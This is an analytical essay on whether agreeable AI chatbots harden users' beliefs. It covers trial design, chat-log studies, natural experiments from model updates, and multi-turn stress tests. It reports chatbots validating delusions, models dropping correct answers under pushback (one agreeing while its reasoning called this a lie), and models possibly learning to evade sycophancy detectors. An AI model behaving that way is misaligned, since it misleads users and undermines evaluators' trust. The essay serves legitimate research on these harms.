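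The researchers should also compare how widely the final ratings spread in each group, not just how much the spread changed within each group. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6 in the group with the standard chatbot, partly because only people who started at 50 or above could take part. Any movement below 50 would widen the spread, whatever caused it. The journal group will have the same restriction, so comparing the two groups' final spreads is more informative.

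The researchers can look for strong effects in a minority of people by comparing the groups' upper quantiles, such as the 95th percentile of the own-side shift, which only 5% of a group exceeds. If the medians match but the 95th percentile is 12 points in the journal group and 30 in the sycophantic group, the chatbot may be affecting a few people strongly. With about 1,500 people in a group, 75 lie above the 95th percentile but only 15 above the 99th, so estimates for the most extreme cases will be imprecise.

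A growth curve model uses the weekly ratings to show whether an effect builds up. The simplest version fits a starting level and a weekly slope for each participant, and estimates the difference in average slope between groups. If certainty rises by half a point more per week with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, the gap after eight weeks is four points. But an effect that fades between conversations may level off within two weeks, so the model should allow the slope to change over time.

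People will also change at different rates. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to allow for this in their three-week trial, but their final weekly models let participants start at different levels while assuming that everyone in a group changed at the same rate. If rates do differ, that assumption can make the estimated trend look more precise than it is.

### When people leave the trial

Participants who dislike flattery may be the first to stop using a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people in the sycophantic group become five points more certain, while the other 200 find the chatbot irritating and don't change. The true average effect is four points, but if those 200 drop out, the average among those who remain is five.

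Some people are likely to drop out of a three-month experiment. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions. In the four-week trial of friendly chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, 21.4% did not complete every time point. Neither trial found significant differences in dropout between the chatbots. The researchers should invite and pay people to complete the surveys even if they stop chatting, so that the analysis can include everyone in their original group. The Talk2AI data from Carrillo and colleagues, by contrast, exclude anyone who missed a session.

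Some people will still drop out. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, dropout was 5.1% among people who debated their belief with the chatbot and 0.8% among those who read a single message. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, and still found that the conversation had an effect of 12.5 points.

That assumption was cautious in an experiment about changing minds, but it could be misleading here. Suppose beliefs in the journal group soften from 80 to 70 over eight weeks. If many people leave the sycophantic group and the researchers assume they stayed at 80, the analysis will show entrenchment that may never have happened. The researchers should test several assumptions, including that the people who left softened as much as the journal group. If the result disappears under a plausible assumption, it isn't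 reliable.

### How many people does it take?

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect compared with the ordinary variation between people. This ratio is d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

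The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. The figures that Costello and colleagues report imply that individual updates had a standard deviation of about 21 points, which gives a rough idea of what each d would mean in the final challenge:

| Difference between two groups | Meaning in the trial | People needed in each group |
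|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | Updates differ by about 4 points | About 390 |
| d = 0.1 | Updates differ by about 2 points | About 1,570 |
| 0.2% against 0.1% | Twice as many people have a severe outcome | About 23,500 |

An experiment could detect the 16-point gap in the earlier example with fewer than 30 people in each group, but a real effect is likely to be much smaller. If the evidence normally lowers a belief by 15 points and eight weeks of agreement reduce that drop by a fifth, the gap is three points, and detecting it would take about 770 people in each group.

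For 1,570 people in each group to finish the week-eight challenge, the researchers must recruit about 2,800 per group, or 11,200 across the four groups. This is because a fifth of each group waits until week twelve and 30% drop out. The trial would be large and expensive, but the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost seven times as many people, though for much shorter sessions.

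A trial of this size could detect a small, common hardening of ordinary beliefs, but not a rare severe outcome such as a delusion. To tell a rate of 0.2% from 0.1%, researchers would need 94,000 people across the four groups. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. If that were the usual rate, detecting a doubling would require about 33,600 people in each group. Shah and Morrin caution that OpenAI's estimate rests on automated analysis, and the rate among healthy volunteers could be much lower, which would require even more people.

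Such a trial would also be indefensible. If it succeeded, about 47 of the 23,500 people in the sycophantic group would have had a severe outcome, compared with 23 or 24 in another group of the same size, so the researchers would have caused about 23 cases. Evidence about severe harm has to come from other sources, such as chat logs and health records.

### Could the trial itself harden beliefs?

Asking people about a belief every week might make them think about it more and defend it better. Ross and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among people who only wrote down their reasons for a financial misconception, the share whose belief became entrenched was 8.8 percentage points higher than among those who did an unrelated task. A chatbot raised the share by 16.8 points, so about half of its apparent effect might have come from people writing down their own reasons.

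Costello and colleagues found no sign of the same problem. Some of their participants rated their belief before explaining the evidence for it, and others rated it afterwards. The average starting ratings were 82.5 and 80.5, respectively, and the chatbot reduced belief by similar amounts in both groups. But those participants explained their belief only once, while people in the proposed trial would keep doing so for eight weeks.

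The journal group addresses much of this objection, because its members also answer the weekly questions and write about their belief. The trial should also include a smaller group that completes only the surveys at the start and end, and then faces the challenge. If the journal group resists the evidence more than this group does, writing and repeated questions have probably hardened beliefs by themselves. This comparison also matters for ordinary users, because people who talk to a chatbot every evening put their reasons into words too.

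### When resistance is reasonable

Some participants, like the parent whose trust in vaccines is well founded, will resist the challenge for good reasons. Counting every small update as entrenchment would make an accurate chatbot look harmful.

For this reason, the researchers should analyse true and false beliefs separately. If a chatbot makes people harder to argue out of both, it is reinforcing whatever they already believe, but if it makes them firmer only in their true beliefs, it may be teaching them something. The Brier scores provide another check, because people who have learned facts should become more accurate about the related claims.

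A challenge to a true belief is harder to design, because strong, honest evidence against the belief may not exist. The messages should contain real but limited evidence, such as a single study with an unusual result, and independent experts should judge beforehand how far it ought to move a fair-minded reader. Fransen and colleagues used strong attacks on beliefs that were largely true, then told participants at the end that they had designed the messages for the experiment and hadn't based them on the truth. That was reasonable for antibiotics and education, but a persuasive attack on vaccines would carry more risk, and some participants might leave before the explanation.

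Some beliefs, including many political ones, can't be classified as true or false. If a chatbot makes people with such beliefs harder to persuade, researchers can report that it increased resistance, but they shouldn't call this a harm without further evidence.

### Protecting the participants

Assigning people at risk of psychosis to weeks of flattery would be unethical. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-playing AI companions, excluded volunteers with earlier medical or psychological diagnoses. The proposed trial should at least exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, people in a current crisis and anyone who reports severe sleep loss. It should also leave out beliefs that would be dangerous to act on, such as the idea that a prescribed medicine is poison.

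Screening makes the results less relevant to the people at greatest risk. It also won't catch everyone at risk, such as Brooks, who had no history of mental illness. The sycophantic chatbot should therefore be no more agreeable than products the public already uses, and it should stop following its instructions to be agreeable whenever a conversation turns to self-harm, violence or stopping treatment.

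A small pilot can reveal unexpected problems. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people before their five-day study of relationship advice. The model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions for every group. An agreeable chatbot with a long memory might cause problems that appear only after several weeks, so a pilot for this trial should run for the full eight weeks.

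Participants also need to know what they are agreeing to. Researchers can tell them that some chatbots are more agreeable than others and that any of them may be wrong, without revealing which kind each person has. In the experiment on warning labels described earlier, a similar notice had little effect on how much the chatbot influenced people, so telling participants this is unlikely to ruin the trial.

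Participants are harder to monitor at home than in a laboratory. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming* (2026) exposed people to chatbot replies that stereotyped their educational background, while researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress and were ready to end a session. Researchers can't watch thousands of people for eight weeks, so software would have to flag worrying messages for a clinician to read the same day.

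The researchers should set the stopping rules before the trial begins. For an individual, they could end the conversations and offer clinical help in any of these cases:

- The participant sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights in a row.
- The participant writes about a special mission, secret messages or harming someone.
- The participant plans to stop a prescribed medicine.
- The participant repeatedly tries to exceed a limit of one hour a day with the chatbot.

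An independent board should be able to end the sycophantic conversations for everyone, and it shouldn't wait for the usual statistical threshold to do so. Suppose four participants have a serious psychiatric emergency during the trial, all in the sycophantic group. If the four main groups were equally risky, the chance of all four cases falling in that group would be (¼)⁴, or 1 in 256. The board would have good reason to act on those cases alone. It should also end the sycophantic conversations early if an interim analysis shows clear entrenchment.

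At the end, the researchers should tell participants which chatbot they had, explain how it was set up to respond, and correct any false claims it made about their belief. As Akbulut and colleagues did, they should also tell people who left partway which condition they were in, and let all participants ask to have their conversations and survey answers permanently deleted.

However, an explanation may not be enough for people whose beliefs have hardened. If the bookseller learned to dismiss her brother's survey from eight weeks of agreement, she may dismiss the researchers' corrections too. The researchers can use the ratings from the challenge to identify participants who hardly responded to strong evidence against a false belief. They should contact those people again after the debriefing, offer them a conversation with someone who knows the subject, and check a few months later whether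 the belief is still causing problems.

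## What can chat records, model changes and simulated users show?

Some of the harms people attribute to chatbots are too rare or too dangerous to study in a randomised trial, but researchers can study them in other ways. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations. They also change their chatbots every few months, sometimes making them more or less agreeable for millions of people at once. Researchers can also have one model play a stubborn user and see how another responds, which puts nobody at risk. These methods mostly measure what chatbots write, and show much less about what users come to believe.

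### Sorting a million conversations

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, studies conversations with a tool called Clio, which lets researchers see patterns without reading people's chats. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied it to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The process had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones.
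2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several written scales.
3. The larger model described what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers.

One scale measured how much a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality. Letting a minor error pass was rated mild, validating a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information was severe. Roughly 1,140 conversations in the sample were severe, or about one in 1,300 (0.076%). At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones daily.

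In the conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude most often went wrong by validating what the user already thought. It rarely made things up. Users typically asked for validation, got it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew over the conversation. This fits the reinforcement argument better than the idea that chatbots introduce false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users told Claude "you've opened my eyes", which sounds more like a change of mind than a strengthened belief, but the category doesn't distinguish between the two. In one group of about 50 such cases, most users continued to believe what Claude had validated. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the conversation showed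 signs that they had adopted a false belief, so people may not notice when this happens to them.

The exact rates are uncertain. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Because severe ratings are rare, even a small error rate could distort the results. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms in this sample, or two thirds of all the severe ratings. The analysis can also miss real cases, because the screening step discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who act on a false belief may never tell the chatbot.

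### People asking for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at more ordinary conversations, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example whether to take a job. The researchers sampled a million chats from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users, and found 37,657 conversations of this kind.

A model assessed whether Claude had been willing to disagree, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly. It classified 9% of the conversations as sycophantic. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common subject than spirituality and accounted for about a third of sycophantic conversations. Sometimes Claude agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing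 only the user's side.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. The topic may explain some of this gap, since people pushed back most often about relationships. But if pushback does make Claude give way, it could affect users in a way the overall rate doesn't measure. In the inoculation experiment described earlier, people became more resistant after reading objections with rebuttals. Someone who argues Claude out of an objection has also seen that objection fail, and may find it easier to dismiss when a friend raises it.

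The judge was itself a Claude model, and the researchers checked only a small subset of its decisions by hand. They also acknowledge that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

A transcript also doesn't show what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in 17 models in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked each model 30 times whether something was good or bad, and kept the topics on which it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. They then started new conversations in which the user preferred the other answer but gave no reasons. The models reversed their position in 5% to 56% of replies.

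Two small models, given only the replies, identified the reversals correctly 52% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues had told the chatbots not to mention the user's preference, which made the flattery harder to spot. Anthropic's judges should do better because they are more capable and have the whole conversation. But a reply can still read like balanced advice when the chatbot would have given a different user the opposite advice in the same tone.

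### Following one person for months

Both Anthropic studies judged each conversation separately, so neither could show a belief hardening over time, but a record of one person's conversations might. In March, the bookseller might write that the cycle lane may be hurting trade, although the baker next door is doing fine. In April, she writes that the lane is hurting trade. By June, she no longer mentions the baker and asks how to claim compensation "since the lane killed our street".

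A model could find every message in which she restates the claim and score how much doubt she expresses. It could also count how often she mentions people who disagree and record whether she gives their reasons or only dismisses them. Her messages about contrary evidence, such as her brother's survey, would be especially informative because they show how she responds to a challenge.

Her wording could change for reasons other than the chatbot's agreement. She may drop "I think" because she has already told the chatbot the story, and leave out the baker because she has mentioned him before. Researchers could compare her wording about the lane with her wording on other subjects she often returns to, where the chatbot was neutral or disagreed with her. If it grows firmer on all of them, agreement probably isn't the cause.

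People also stop writing about beliefs they have given up. Suppose 50 users are 80% sure of something in March and another 50 are 50% sure, for an average of 65%. By June the doubtful half have lost interest and stopped mentioning it. The average among those who still mention it is 80%, although nobody has become surer. Comparing each person with their own earlier messages removes this false increase, but the people whose beliefs weakened and who stopped writing about them are still missing from the data.

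Chat records are also hard to study over time, because Anthropic keeps standard Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period and linking one person's chats over months is more intrusive than classifying each chat separately. Volunteers could donate their records, as the 19 people in the study of delusional conversations did. If they also rated their beliefs every month, researchers could check whether firmer wording in the chats goes with firmer belief.

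### When a company changes the chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT more sycophantic for a few days. An update to GPT-4o reached all users by Friday 25 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

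Researchers can treat a sudden change like this as a natural experiment. An interrupted time series measures an outcome repeatedly before and after the change, and compares what happened with what the earlier trend predicted. A simple version is

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × week + β₂ × After + β₃ × After × weeks since the change + error

After is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend.

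Suppose a company withdraws an agreeable model when 30% of users who restate a belief express no doubt about it, and that share is rising by half a percentage point a week. At that rate, it would reach 32% four weeks later. If it is actually 28%, it is four points below the trend. If users of a rival chatbot that didn't change are also one point below their own trend, the estimated effect of the withdrawal is a three-point reduction.

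The April update is a poor test of entrenchment because a few days of extra flattery are unlikely to entrench a belief that would otherwise take weeks to harden. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so any effect might not come from sycophancy alone. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it publicly explained why, which may have made users more suspicious of flattery.

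People used GPT-4o for much longer before OpenAI retired it in 2026, but by then many of them had chosen to keep using it. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would replace its earlier models. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that users protested so strongly that OpenAI reinstated GPT-4o just over a day later. OpenAI also promised to make GPT-5 warmer. On 3 October, it changed ChatGPT's default model again to improve how ChatGPT handled users in distress, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes. The people who still had GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it were probably unusually attached to it, and some may have moved to another agreeable chatbot.

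Even without these complications, the retirement couldn't show whether GPT-4o had entrenched beliefs, because an entrenched belief should persist after the chatbot is gone. If users were just as certain a month later, GPT-4o might have had a lasting effect on their beliefs or no effect at all. The release of an agreeable model is a better test, if the model stays in use for long enough and researchers were already measuring beliefs before its release.

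Sharma and colleagues used part of this approach to track a trend in Claude's conversations. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rise was spread over several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a more sudden jump. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

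The mix of conversations that people chose to rate may have changed too. For example, 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations might be worrying, and another 500 might be complaints about mistakes. If a better model eliminated 450 of those complaints, the worrying share would rise from 5% to about 9%, even though the number of worrying conversations stayed the same. The analysis also didn't include another company's chatbot for comparison. It mainly measured the potential for harm in a conversation, so even a clear jump in June would not have shown that people's beliefs had hardened.

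Tracking beliefs over time would require regular reports from people outside the chats. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports an April 2026 survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists, in which 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot and 15% reported patients with distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and one survey can't show a trend. If the same psychologists had answered every month since early 2025, researchers could at least have looked for a change after each new model.

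### Stubborn users who don't exist

The simplest simulated users follow a script. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one such test, SycEval, which produced the figures from Fanous and colleagues given earlier. A chatbot answers a question, and the simulated user responds with four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The user first makes a plain objection, then appeals to authority, then gives a justification and finally cites a source. Another model checks whether the chatbot has abandoned a correct answer.

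Real users respond to what the chatbot writes, so *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a model to play a confidently mistaken user who made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 conversations, the user assumed something false, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In the other, the user asked for advice that rested on a stereotype. A judge scored each reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (asserting the user's claim as a general truth). The table gives the percentage of conversations in which a reply scored 0.

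| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include a few conversations (2% to 8%) in which the model failed to give the correct answer in its first reply. In the rest, the model answered correctly at first but later agreed with the false claim. A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures, which matters for people like Allan Brooks, who kept returning to one idea. Some models also seemed to have the correct answer when they agreed with a false one. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed even though its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie.

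The judge's verdict matched a human's on 88 of the 100 replies checked, but even rare errors add up over a long conversation. If the judge wrongly recorded a collapse in 1% of replies, about 22% of 25-turn conversations would end by mistake. The true rate of such errors is probably lower, since GPT-5.6 Terra got through five turns on all 100 stereotypes without a recorded collapse. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which may have raised its score.

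Model rankings depend partly on the test. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also placed Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic models, this time for validating people in work and personal conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic. Yet a smaller Gemini model, Gemini 3 Flash, had the lowest reversal rate of the 17 models Jiang and colleagues tested. A model that resists a stated preference in one reply may still give in over 20 turns of argument.

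SPINE's simulated users were mistaken, not delusional. DelusionEval, described earlier, comes closer to the reported cases because it starts from real users' transcripts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the October 2025 update raised ChatGPT's share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92% on psychosis-related prompts and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. These are large improvements in the replies, but the tests don't show whether better replies would make a deluded person doubt the delusion.

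SPINE can't show this either, because Tang and colleagues instructed the simulated user never to concede. A good answer might have persuaded a real person by turn three, or the person might have grown bored and left. The test also ends once the chatbot gives way, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would correct itself later.

### What a falling sycophancy rate means

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. The prompts were designed to provoke sycophancy, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons for longer. The GPT-4o tested was the latest version, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025.

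OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. GPT-5 may therefore have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the scoring method detects while still choosing facts that suit the user. Early tests with real users are somewhat reassuring, since GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. But the system card doesn't give the starting rate, so a 75% fall could mean from 40% of replies to 10%, or from 4% to 1%.

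Newer models have continued to improve on some measures. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's test of relationship advice. Each model continued real conversations in which older versions of Claude had already been sycophantic, so the test measures how well a model recovers, not how often it flatters people in general. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 reduced sycophancy further. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6, but also slightly more replies that were too discouraging or moralising.

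Progress hasn't been uniform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert something false when its standing instructions called for it and the harm seemed low. This behavior is different from agreeing with a user, so a lower sycophancy score doesn't guarantee honesty in other situations.

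Nobody can tell from these rates how many beliefs have hardened. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, found that most methods leave people out of the assessment. The experiments described earlier suggest that the relationship between sycophancy and hardened beliefs isn't simple, since a sycophantic default chatbot made people's choices more moderate, and one-sided facts seemed to harden attitudes more than praise did.

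Companies could measure beliefs during the tests they already run. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare it with the existing one. The tests before the April 2025 update recorded how people used the new version and whether they liked it. OpenAI released it partly because they did, although some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. With users' consent, the company could assign the two versions at random, ask people how sure they are of a belief they have discussed with the chatbot, and ask again after they read good evidence against it.

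## Is reinforcement a greater harm than persuasion, and do safety tests look for it?

Tests like that would also help settle whether chatbots do more harm by hardening beliefs than by changing them. To compare the two, researchers need to know how many people each affects, how strongly and for how long, and how much harm the resulting beliefs do. They have measured the size and duration of persuasion fairly well but know much less about reinforcement, so any comparison relies partly on guesses.

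### A comparison with made-up numbers

In a hypothetical population of a million chatbot users, a political group gets 20,000 to talk to a chatbot that argues for a false claim. Each becomes ten points more confident in the claim on a 100-point scale, which is close to the average effect in the 2025 persuasion experiments. In the two follow-ups described earlier, about 39% of the effect remained after one month and a seventh after ten. Over ten months, that adds up to roughly the same as the full effect lasting three months and then disappearing.

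Another 100,000 users regularly discuss a different false belief with a default chatbot that tends to agree with them. Suppose each ends up one point more confident than they would have been without the chatbot. The extra point lasts all year because the conversations continue.

| | Persuasion campaign | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Average effect | 10 points | 1 point |
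| Duration | 3 months | 12 months |
| Cost of one point for one month | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Total harm | 600,000 units | 1,200,000 units |

On these assumptions, reinforcement does twice as much harm as persuasion, although its effect on each person is a tenth as large. Persuasion would do more harm if the campaign reached more than 40,000 people, or if each point of persuasion were more than twice as harmful as a point of reinforcement.

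The weakest assumption is the one-point effect, because even its direction is uncertain. If the effect were half a point, the two harms would be equal. If default chatbots make people more moderate, as they did in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the effect is negative and the second column shows a benefit. To detect an effect of half a point, an experiment would need about 28,000 people in each group, if their answers varied as much as those in the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues. Nobody has tested a default chatbot's effect on existing beliefs at close to that scale.

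The averages also leave out the worst outcomes of both persuasion and reinforcement. A fraudster's chatbot might persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings, and an agreeable chatbot might reinforce a person's delusion until he loses his job and his marriage. A few such cases could outweigh thousands of small shifts in opinion, but nobody has a reliable count of either kind.

### Why reinforcement might do more harm

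People already bring their beliefs to chatbots without a campaign encouraging them to. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information. If those chatbots tended to agree with their users, the effect would have reached millions of people without anyone planning it.

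A campaign has to find people and persuade them to start talking to a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes two experiments that put the cost of persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The researchers also found that traditional methods are currently easier to use on a large scale. An agreeable chatbot doesn't need a campaign to recruit users, because they open it themselves, and there is no campaigner for a company to ban or a prosecutor to charge.

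Users' preferences may not correct the problem either, since people often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. But Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a CIP survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished AI did a better job of offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. People may ask for more disagreement in a survey than they would choose in a conversation, but the result suggests that a less agreeable chatbot could still attract users.

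### Why persuasion might do more harm

Many of the beliefs that chatbots reinforce are true, and many of the false ones do little harm. If the bookseller is wrong about the cycle lane, she may waste some evenings writing to the council. A persuader, by contrast, can choose a belief that matters and a person whose decision counts, such as an undecided voter in a close race or someone whose money could be stolen.

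Suppose a candidate leads by 2,000 votes. If a campaign gets 1,001 of her supporters to vote for her opponent, she loses. If chatbots make 20,000 people on each side more certain of their existing choice, the result may not change. The added certainty could still matter if it raised turnout on one side or made the losers less willing to accept the result, but those effects are less direct.

People who want to persuade others can also train a chatbot to do it better. LSE reports that in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than models without that training. An agreeable default chatbot instead reinforces whatever its users already believe, because it has no particular view to promote.

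A persuasion campaign also reinforces beliefs. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes experiments, published in Nature, in which chatbots argued for a candidate during the 2024 US presidential election and elsewhere. The chatbots strengthened supporters' views, so some of the harm in the first column of the table would itself be reinforcement. They seemed even more effective with people who initially opposed the candidate, although supporters may have had less room to move on the scale.

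Experiments have repeatedly shown that chatbots can persuade, but none has yet established that default chatbots harden false beliefs on average, compared with no chatbot. That missing estimate is the most important evidence for the strong version of the claim.

### Do chatbots draw people away from fringe views?

The best-known argument that chatbots do the opposite is John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the article compares chatbots with radio and television, which gave more weight to experts and elites, and uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

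The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes Burn-Murdoch's method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, and gave half of them political opinions based on the survey. The simulated users then discussed political subjects with leading chatbots. To estimate where each user would end up, Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average of the user's initial opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). He concluded that chatbots would draw people away from extreme positions and toward those of experts.

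With this formula, a user moves toward the middle whenever the chatbot's reply is more moderate than the user's opinion. Someone who starts at 90 and gets a reply at 50 finishes at 82, because 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. The simulation can show which positions chatbots take, but the 20% weight on the reply is an assumption about how people respond.

Rosen-Birch objects that the assumption comes from persuasion experiments whose chatbots were instructed to persuade. For those chatbots, 20% is not wildly wrong, since it means a person at 25 who heard the case for 100 would move 15 points, about as far as people who initially disagreed moved in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a chatbot that is helping someone draft a letter probably has less influence than one that argues with them for nine minutes.

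He also argues that the analysis ignores sycophancy. That seems too strong, because half of the simulated users had opinions for a chatbot to agree with, and any agreement could have affected its replies. But the method doesn't measure certainty or resistance to counterarguments, so it would miss the change if the user who moves from 90 to 82 had also learned several answers to the strongest objection.

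*AI Pandering*, a political science preprint, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Chatbots moved toward users' initial viewpoints in 60% to 90% of conversations, and did so most with extreme personas. They recommended different news sources and expressed different confidence in the same facts depending on the user's politics. In some conversations they also encouraged users to act on the views users already held.

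Both results could be right. Suppose a chatbot would normally take a position at 50, but moves to 70 when it talks to someone at 90. It has pandered by 20 points, yet its reply is still more moderate than the user's view, so the Financial Times formula predicts that the user will move to 86. A user with a fringe opinion would hear an objection, but a weaker one than a neutral user would. Neither analysis measured how real people react to that weaker objection, which could soften the opinion or make it easier to defend.

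### Dangerous influence in OpenAI's frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy of this kind. An earlier version included persuasion. The current one tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five conditions:

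1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
5. People would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these conditions and that many of its risks need solutions from society. Slow reinforcement would have even more trouble meeting them. Press reports link the delusion cases to at least 14 deaths, far below the threshold, and nobody yet has a standard test for hardened beliefs. It is less clear whether reinforcement meets the fifth condition. People don't feel gradual hardening straight away, but a belief that evidence can no longer change might count as a harm without a remedy,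 though Allan Brooks did recover once he found a source he trusted.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the framework and described changes to monitoring, security and the training of powerful models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified a new model as a critical cybersecurity risk.

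OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways the company handles persuasion. OpenAI restricts political campaigning with its products, investigates misuse such as influence operations, and publishes a Model Spec on how its models should behave. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

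The first two measures are meant to catch people who misuse a chatbot, so they wouldn't detect one that agrees too readily with an ordinary user. The Model Spec is more relevant. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that a revision in October 2026 included honesty and human agency among five core values. Models should help users make their own decisions, although OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. As described earlier, OpenAI also tests models before release for sycophancy, which might harden users' beliefs, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs harden.

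OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three levels of danger for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

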